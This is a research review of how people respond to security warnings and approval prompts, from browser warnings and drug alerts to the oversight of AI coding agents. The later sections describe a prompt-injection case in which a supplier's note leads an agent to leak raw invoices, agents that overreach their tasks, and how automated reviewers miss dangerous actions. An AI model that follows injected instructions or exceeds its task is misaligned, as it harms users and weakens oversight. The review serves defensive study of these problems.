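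In Akhawe and Felt's records, people continued past certificate warnings far more often in Chrome than in Firefox. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much of this gap came from the warning's design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Over ten days in August 2013, they showed people either Chrome's standard warning or one of six alternatives, and recorded 130,754 warnings.

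People continued past 67.9% of Chrome's standard warnings and 56.1% of the copies of Firefox's warning. Allowing for Firefox's final confirmation dialog, which the copies lacked, the researchers attribute 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers to the design of the warnings.

Most of the details Felt and colleagues tested made little difference. Removing the human figure from their copy of the Firefox warning had no effect, and neither did restyling the copy to look like a Google product. Adding a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning changed the click-through rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. To get past the Firefox copy, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" and then a second button, and 98% of those who clicked the first also clicked the second. Felt and colleagues suspect that the Firefox warning's advantage came from its text,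 layout or default button.

The following year, *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues) tested new text and a new design for Chrome's warning. The text used no technical terms. The design gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

| Text | Design | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 30.9% |
| New | Original | 32.1% |
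| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text had almost no effect by itself. The new design was clearly necessary for the improvement, but the text may have helped in combination with it, since nobody tested the new design with the old text. After Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014, the share of warnings at which people turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later. However, most people saw no more than one of these warnings a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new design.

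Understanding improved much less. In one of several short surveys, the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "a hacker might read the email" over "the computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk, whichever browser's text they read.

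Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings involved real attacks, so their results do not show how often people turned back from attacks or from safe sites. The design promoted the same choice on every site, and it probably made people turn back when less suspicious without making them better at recognising attacks. Similarly, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, an online study with 733 participants, found that some redesigned warnings improved people's understanding and made them want to act more safely. However, it could not show that people responded differently to high and low risks.

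Extra caution usually has little downside when it means leaving a website, but it can have a large one with an agent. Suppose a new design made people refuse an extra 27% of requests, whether harmful or not. In the example of 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, people would catch about three more harmful requests and refuse 267 more harmless ones. A design that favours refusal therefore suits prompts that appear because software has detected a problem, rather than routine requests to run a command.

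A hidden override can also drive people away. Some participants in the older study by Sunshine and colleagues asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox's warning too complicated to get past. Mozilla later redesigned that warning, and its goals included improving understanding and keeping people from switching to another browser. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* reports that the redesign met its goals. Users of a coding agent can escape more easily, by switching off the prompts.

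### Making a reflexive yes impossible

Some services make people type a project's name before they can delete it. The closest evidence for this practice is the dialog experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people were far more likely to respond to the important text when they had to retype it. But typing only draws attention to the words that people have to type. In the branch-deletion incident, the user could have typed the pattern of branch names correctly without knowing whose work it matched.

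A delay prevents an instant click, but people can spend it looking at something else. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested an installation dialog that had both a delay and a moving highlight, so nobody knows how much the delay contributed. In the visual search experiments, forcing slower responses did not help people find rare targets.

Designers of login systems have gone further by making approval depend on information that the account's owner should not have when someone else is trying to log in. Many organisations ask people to confirm each login by tapping "Approve" on their phone. Someone who has stolen a password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the account's owner approves one by mistake or to make them stop. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, a post for Microsoft, says about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. If each request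 had an independent 1% chance of being approved, the chance that at least one of a hundred would be approved is 63%. The real figure could be much lower, since some people would never accept one.

With number matching, the login screen displays a two-digit number, and the account owner has to type it into an app on their phone. If someone else started the login, the number is on that person's screen, so the owner can't approve the request, even out of habit. The attacker would have to give the owner the number some other way, such as by phone, and persuade them to enter it.

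Weinert reports that in Microsoft's studies of its customers, number matching "eliminated" these attacks when the prompt also showed where the login came from and which app it was for. The post gives no figures or method and doesn't separate the effect of the number from that of the extra details. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends number matching as a stopgap for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant logins, but does not measure its effect. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft has since made number matching standard for these approvals. There seems to be no published controlled experiment on the typed version.

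In a weaker version, both screens show a code and the person compares them before tapping "Approve". Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested this in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* with 65 people, who each answered 24 login requests. In half of the requests, the codes did not match, as would happen if the request came from an attacker's login. Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine requests and 49.6% of the mismatched ones, yet 72% of participants said afterwards that they always or often checked the code.

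The researchers call this detection rate close to chance, but participants refused only 3% of the genuine logins, whereas somebody guessing would have refused half. The participants' d′ was about 1.9, so many of them were using the codes some of the time. In earlier work by Jubur and colleagues on approvals without such codes, people detected 31% of attacks.

Comparing codes added little time. Participants took an average of 8.1 seconds to answer a genuine request. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) found an average of 7.8 seconds for plain approvals in nine months of login records from 2,559 people at a university, after discarding the slowest 5%. The two settings differ, and the times may be similar partly because many participants didn't compare the codes.

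People often skip the comparison when they can, which is the argument for making them type the number from the login screen. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in "Just Tap" Push-based Authentication* (Prakash, Chua and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument, based on a simulation in which an attacker logged in at the same moment as the user. Only 5% of 75 users raised doubts, and most approved both requests. The paper proposes making people copy something from the login screen, such as a number or the direction in which to drag a key. It studied how usable these designs were, but not how many attacks they stopped.

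Number matching would not work in the same way for an AI agent. It distinguishes a login the person started from one somebody else started, but an agent's harmful and harmless requests both come from a task the person started. If the agent's prompt displayed a number to copy, the person could copy it just as easily for a dangerous command. Copying the number would show that somebody was present, but not that they had assessed the command.

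### Questions before the decision

Another approach is to make people think before they see the proposed answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) concluded in *To Trust or to Think* that such devices, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", can reduce overreliance on AI advice in decision-making. One way is to ask for the person's own judgement first. For an agent's request, that could mean asking which files the task should change before showing which files the command would change.

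Later research has also looked at whether explaining the AI's advice helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work from 2021 and 2023 as evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI too much unless they also make its answer easier to check. This research concerns advice rather than permission, and someone who sees an approval prompt may only want to dismiss it, unlike someone who asks for advice, who usually wants to make a decision.

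In an older experiment, described in *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, Villamarín Salomón (2009) changed an email program so that a permission dialog asked people questions about a risky attachment before they could open it. The questions covered things the software could not determine, such as whether the person knew the sender and had expected the file. Depending on the answers, the program allowed the attachment or advised against opening it. The options appeared in a different order each time, and the final one stayed inactive for a while.

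Thirteen people played an office worker with ten emails to process. Two attachments were necessary for the work, and the other eight were risks the worker had no good reason to take. Participants opened 79% of the unjustified attachments with the program's ordinary dialogs, which gave no warning, and 52% with dialogs that asked questions. With the questions, they still opened nearly all of the attachments they needed, so they were not simply refusing everything.

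The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. Everyone used the ordinary dialogs first, so practice may have helped in the second round. Villamarín Salomón also dropped the five people who had opened fewer than half of the unjustified attachments in the first round. That left the people who had done worst, and people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever the dialog looks like. The new dialogs also combined questions, shuffled options and a delay, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

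Participants rated the questions only 2.4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Someone who wanted to open a file could also lie and say they had expected it, and the program could not check.

### Making people answer for their approvals

Audited dialogs try to discourage such lies by warning people that their answers will go to the organisation's auditors, who can penalise them for taking unjustified risks. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón introduced the idea in 2007 in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*. The dissertation describes a test with seven people, who did the same email tasks as the thirteen described above.

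The first time a participant opened an unjustified attachment, the program locked them out of their email for three minutes. The second time, it locked them out for six minutes. Each time after that, it locked them out for another six minutes and took a dollar from their pay. The share of unjustified attachments that participants opened fell from 66% to 27%, and all seven participants still opened both of the attachments they needed.

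This is a larger fall than the questions produced without audits (39 points compared with 27), but the groups were tiny. Participants also received a penalty and an explanation within seconds of each mistake, because the risky attachments were already marked in the software. They may have improved because they learned what a bad attachment looked like rather than because they feared the auditors. Real auditors might take days to find a mistake, or might miss it entirely.

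Participants disliked the system, rating their willingness to recommend it to a friend at 1.9 out of 5. Some thought the penalties were unfair because the message seemed to come from a colleague, and they hadn't considered that someone might have forged it. The homeowner who shared the "Kitchen" folder would have a similar complaint.

In a separate experiment, Villamarín Salomón instead gave people praise and prizes for refusing unjustified attachments and accepting the ones they needed. They improved significantly more than the people who faced penalties, finished the work faster, and rated their willingness to recommend the system at 3.4. They kept their better habits after several weeks of using only ordinary email software. Both experiments tested small groups in a laboratory, and they used different mixtures of safe and risky attachments.

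A company would need to know which requests were harmful before it could reward or penalise people for their answers to an agent. The dissertation solves this by having auditors send test messages whose risk they already know. A company could likewise plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among an agent's requests.

### Showing what the action would do

None of these changes helps someone who lacks the facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested prompts that supply them. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. As with the "Kitchen" folder, nothing in the request reveals the problem.

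The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The first version gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps in a statement of the action's consequences. For the invoice request, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it.

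| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests at each step, but also slightly fewer safe ones, so part of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate this from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, which is measured by d′. Between the plain prompt and the statement of consequences, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. If d′ had not changed, the observed increase in refusals of safe requests would have raised the share of unsafe requests refused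 from 45% to about 57%, but it rose to 76%. On this estimate, about three-fifths of the improvement came from telling the two kinds of request apart more accurately. The redesigned browser warnings have not been shown to achieve this.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, people with the statement of consequences approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the statement decided about five seconds faster. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

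People may also trust the statement when it is wrong. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested shows this danger, because its green ticks repeated the agent's mistaken claims. The system in this experiment uses separate software to record what the agent does and trace where each file came from. In a test without human participants, this software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Participants in the experiment saw only correct statements, so the researchers have yet to test whether people notice when one is wrong.

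Because it takes time to read, the statement of consequences would add about 4.7 hours compared with the plain prompt over the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example. If people performed as they did in the experiment, they would catch three more of the ten harmful requests but also refuse 58 more of the harmless ones. With harmful requests so rare, they would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. They might also stop reading the statement after the first few dozen prompts, which the experiment's single session of about 20 minutes could not test.

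### Evidence and costs compared

Only a few of these changes have evidence from more than one session. In the table, "weeks" means researchers measured the effect after at least several weeks.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | Cost | Tested over weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent safe button and hidden override | Strong that more people turn back; no evidence that they recognise real attacks better | More false refusals; some people may look for a way around the warning | Yes, for months, but with rare warnings |
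| One extra click | Strong that a simple second click deters few people | One click | No, ten days |
| Typing a name before deletion | Indirect, from an experiment on retyping text | Several seconds per prompt | No |
| Delay | Weak, because researchers tested it with other changes | Waiting time on every prompt | No |
| Comparing codes at login | Moderate; one laboratory study, in which people approved half of the mismatched requests | Little measured time | No |
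| Typing a matching number at login | Clear reasoning, but no published measurements | Typing two digits | In wide use, with no published results over time |
| Questions before the decision | Weak for permission dialogs; 13 people, with several changes at once | Effort, and questions that people find unhelpful | No |
| Audits with penalties | Weak; seven people | Lockouts, lost pay and resentment | No, although the effect of rewards lasted several weeks |
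| Exact arguments and a full log | Moderate; one experiment with 20 people per version | About 22 more seconds than a plain prompt | No |
| Statement of consequences | Uncertain advantage over a full log | About 17 more seconds than a plain prompt, and a risk of misplaced trust | No |

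## Asking less often, and about larger decisions

A prompt that explains an action's consequences takes longer to read, so designers have more reason to show it less often. But asking less often won't necessarily lead people to refuse the right requests, because removing prompts also changes which requests they see. Microsoft and several hospitals tried cutting their prompts years before AI agents became common.

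### Windows permission prompts

Microsoft released Windows Vista to the public in 2007 with a feature called User Account Control. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* explains that a dialog appears when someone starts a task that needs an administrator's powers, such as installing a program, and that the task gets those powers only if the person clicks "Yes". Computerworld reports that people hated the feature and that Microsoft had to cut the number of prompts even before launching Vista.

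The cuts continued, and according to OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control*, the number of programs that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with a prompt fell much less, from 50% to 33%. Many of the programs that stopped triggering prompts may have had few users, and Windows itself caused 40% of the prompts.

Microsoft said that the next version of Windows, Windows 7, would show 29% fewer prompts, and a senior executive cited "click fatigue" as a reason. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 by default prompts users when a program tries to change the computer but not when they change Windows settings themselves. People learn little from a prompt about a change they have just requested. A coding agent would be showing such a prompt if it asked a programmer who had just typed "run the tests"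 for permission to run them. Skipping these prompts is safe only if the software can distinguish a person's request from one faked by a malicious program.

These figures measure how often people see prompts, not how well they decide when they see one. Someone who sees a prompt in a third of sessions instead of half may still click "Yes" every time.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital records also show how people responded to the prompts that remained. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact dangerously with another the patient is taking, the ordering system shows an alert. The doctor can cancel one of the drugs, or override the alert and go ahead, much as a programmer approves an agent's request.

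Doctors override most of these alerts. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. Many of these overrides were probably sensible. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of all the alerts there were for one pairing of two kinds of blood thinner.

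Ranking alerts by severity seems to make doctors more likely to heed them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two medical centres that used the same checking service. Doctors heeded 29% of alerts at the centre that displayed them differently according to severity, and 10% at the centre that did not.

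Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the centre that ranked its alerts and 34% at the other, but the first centre did not let doctors override these alerts, so its 100% doesn't measure their attention. Moderately severe alerts are a better test, because doctors at both centres could override them. They accepted 29% at the centre with ranking and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with nearly the same figures, suggests that doctors at the centre with ranking had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. However, the two centres may have differed in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of fewer interruptions.

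Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston first increased its number of alerts and later reduced it. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) covers the increase, which followed the hospital's switch in 2015 from its own ordering system to a commercial one. Interaction alerts that interrupted doctors rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and the share that doctors heeded fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. The new system flagged more unimportant interactions, which explains some of the fall. But doctors also heeded a smaller share of alerts about the same pairs of drugs. For citalopram and omeprazole, the most common pair of medium severity, the share fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

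If the number of alerts had caused most of this fall, halving that number should have reversed much of it. In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which cut interaction alerts by 50.5%. Doctors then heeded 12.7% of the most severe alerts, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of the medium-severity ones, up from 6.9%.

Wright and colleagues conclude that the timing and design of the alerts probably mattered more than their number. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug. The new one saved the alerts until the doctor signed the orders, then showed them together, with a single button to override them all. An AI agent that held its requests until a convenient moment could create the same problem.

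Doctors still saw other medication alerts, such as those about allergies, so the cut reduced the total only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors who had already stopped trusting the system may also have needed longer to start reading alerts again.

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore went further in 2014 and switched off every interaction alert of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that, among orders that triggered a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 and the share that doctors heeded rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. This small rise may not mean that doctors read the alerts more closely, since only severe alerts remained. If doctors had always heeded 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. Doctors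 did not heed other kinds of alert more often either. They heeded 7.7% of alerts about duplicate drugs both before and after the change, and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts after it.

Making a risky order harder to place had a much larger effect. In a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, some doctors got an alert that blocked the order when they prescribed the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. They usually had to call the pharmacy to go ahead. Penn Medicine reports that they gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where pharmacists intervened as before.

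After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients. Doctors in the group with the stop received 194 alerts, so the stop led them to drop roughly 85 orders they would otherwise have kept, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. These figures don't show how many patients the stop protected. A near-absolute stop works best for actions that nobody should ever want, because it also obstructs people who have a good reason to go ahead.

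### Standing rules and the "ask" option

Users of AI agents can reduce the number of prompts themselves by writing standing rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 American adults who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

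One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The rest set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell under none of these rules and ran automatically.

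| How the group decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action by hand | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated reviewer first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In Yan's statistical model, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action by hand. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer, but that gap was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

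Most of the standing rules left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules turned 199 cases of overreach into prompts, and people approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through another 15. So someone had approved about nine in ten of the unwanted actions that went ahead in this group when prompted. The rules didn't reliably save time either. Writing them and answering the remaining prompts took an average of 128.8 seconds, compared with 142.1 seconds for deciding every action by hand.

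A simple fatigue account predicts the opposite result, since people who see fewer prompts should have more attention for each one. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because people with rules spent about 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 7.9 seconds for people without them. However, the actions that ran automatically may have been the quickest to judge, which would raise the average time for the rest. Overreach was also more common in the prompts that people with rules saw (52%, compared with 39% for those who decided everything), which should have made them more ready to refuse.

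But 18 prompts are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the results show that people can approve a great deal of overreach even when they aren't worn down. We can't tell from these results how rules would affect a programmer who would otherwise answer hundreds of prompts.

It is unclear why the people with rules approved more. Choosing "ask" may have felt like a precaution in itself, or led them to expect that they would usually say yes. As explained earlier, the prompts that "never" rules removed can explain only part of the gap. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the others were complete, but the gap was 25.0 points even among the people originally assigned at random. Only 16 of those had rules, and nobody in the experiment risked real money or data.

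Some participants approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone how the agent should handle two examples of each kind of action. Participants with rules later saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. Seeing the action in context may have changed their minds, or they may have thought less about the prompt than about the earlier question.

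People had some reason to prefer "ask" rules. In 66 cases, a person had given different answers to the two examples of one kind of action, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. The "never" rules were also broad enough to block 11 actions that the tasks required, along with 31 cases of overreach. Still, when people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

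Yan suggests helping people write narrower rules. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one person, for example, the software could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The software would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test of Yan's prototype, a language model sorted an agent's tools by what they could do. With a "never" rule in place, it failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

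### How often to check a long task

An agent can also ask people to judge several steps at once, such as by approving a plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, though not necessarily because they have noticed a danger. People can also check the work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing when they should do so.

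The researchers first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and checked each step until they found the mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there. The model therefore includes the time needed to confirm a result, diagnose an error, correct it and redo the affected steps. The researchers assumed that one error spoils every later step.

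Suppose a person has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose i+1 to m + correct m + redo m to j + R(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur, and R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step k. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for each check.

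A two-step task shows the trade-off. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to confirm a result, 5 seconds to inspect one step for an error and 60 seconds to redo a step. The person will check at the end anyway and must decide whether to check after the first step too. If the first step is correct, the early check adds 10 seconds. If it is wrong, the early check catches the error before the agent builds a second step on it, which saves 60 seconds of rework. If only the second step is wrong, the person already knows the first was right and saves 5 seconds of inspection.

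With an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time, the early check adds an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 seconds and saves 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 = 12.8 seconds, so it is worth doing. At 90%, it adds 9 seconds and saves about 6.5, so checking only at the end is faster. The two options take the same time on average at about 87%. In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had the person check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time, but only once, at the end, when it was right 99% of the time.

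They then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule and 265 seconds with the single check, a saving of 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the model's schedule. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late. Each check took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider. Asking about larger decisions therefore means fewer but slower checks, and an error can spread further before anyone sees it.

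The experiment probably favoured the extra checks, since six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have been error-free. They also didn't ask anyone to check every step, so the result doesn't show how the schedule compares with ordinary approval prompts.

The model's least realistic assumption is that people always recognise an error when they check. In the researchers' earlier study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also minimises time rather than harm, so it doesn't distinguish a badly edited image, which someone can redo, from an email to the wrong person, which they can't take back. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

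### Automated review

An automated reviewer can take over most approvals. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because people can usually inspect and reverse the edits later. Actions covered by a user's narrow "allow" rules also skip review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

It works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If this check blocks the action, the model rereads the same record and reasons about it before deciding.

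In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases. In the later experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands.

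The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. People who answer prompts have no such protection from a persuasive summary. But the removals also leave the reviewer without some facts, such as whether the agent found or made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

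In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. It might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A person shown only a command, by contrast, knows what they wanted but may not see what the command will do. When software reviews each action, the user's original instructions have to serve as their consent, so vague instructions become riskier.

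After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software prompts the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A company could instead ask a person about every action the reviewer flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate would flag about eight harmful requests and four harmless ones. The person would then answer about 12 prompts instead of 1,000, and about two-thirds of them would involve harmful requests.

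That should make it easier to justify a refusal, but it wouldn't guarantee one. Yan's automated reviewer passed ten prompts on to people. Seven of them were overreach, and people still approved nearly half of those seven. The person would also never see the two harmful requests that the reviewer missed.

Anthropic decides most of what counts as dangerous. It writes the reviewer's fixed instructions and supplies more than 20 default rules about what to block. By default, only the code repository the person is working in counts as trusted. Users can add trusted services, further restrictions and exceptions, and a company's administrators can choose the approval mode for everyone. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

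In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Many affected users will probably never look at its rules, much as website visitors left pre-ticked boxes ticked. The default rules seem sensible, but people who accept them without reading them are letting Anthropic decide for them rather than making their own decisions in advance.

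### Changes that wait for review

If people can undo an action, they don't have to judge it before it happens. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that lets people undo an agent's changes to files. When an agent edits or deletes something, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent carries on as if the change had taken effect. At the end, the person sees a list of files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes.

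YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. If no rule covers a file, YoloFS asks the person, who can answer once or save a rule that applies to any command that touches that file or folder. Only the person can make changes permanent, grant access or alter the rules.

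Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting tool also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, but in the other three it saw the changes and considered them normal. In one of those three, a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for an ordinary part of publishing the software. The user could still have rejected the deletion, because YoloFS had not yet applied it.

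On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task and completed 99% of the tasks. Without YoloFS, it needed 0.9 answers and completed 98%. Codex also needed 0.4 answers, because it asked only when a command had to run outside its restricted environment, and it completed every task. But Codex's prompts showed commands, some of them very long, whereas YoloFS named the file that a command was trying to open.

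No people took part in these tests. A program answered the prompts and always allowed the action, and the count of answers excluded the final review. The tests therefore don't show how often a person would spot the three cases that the agent accepted. A deleted folder would stand out in those projects, which had at most 41 lines of code, but after a long session it might be one entry among hundreds. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who reviewed finished code fixed only 39% of its silent defects, although checking a list of deleted files should be easier than finding a subtle error in a calculation.

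YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer. In the kitchen example, it could hold back the copy of the bank statement but could not recall it once the builder had received it. It also has no control over payments, emails or changes to a remote database. A prompt beforehand is hardest to replace for these actions.

Larger decisions may be rare. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so software that prompted only for those would show about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. The software would first have to recognise these actions, and the person would still need to know what each one would do.
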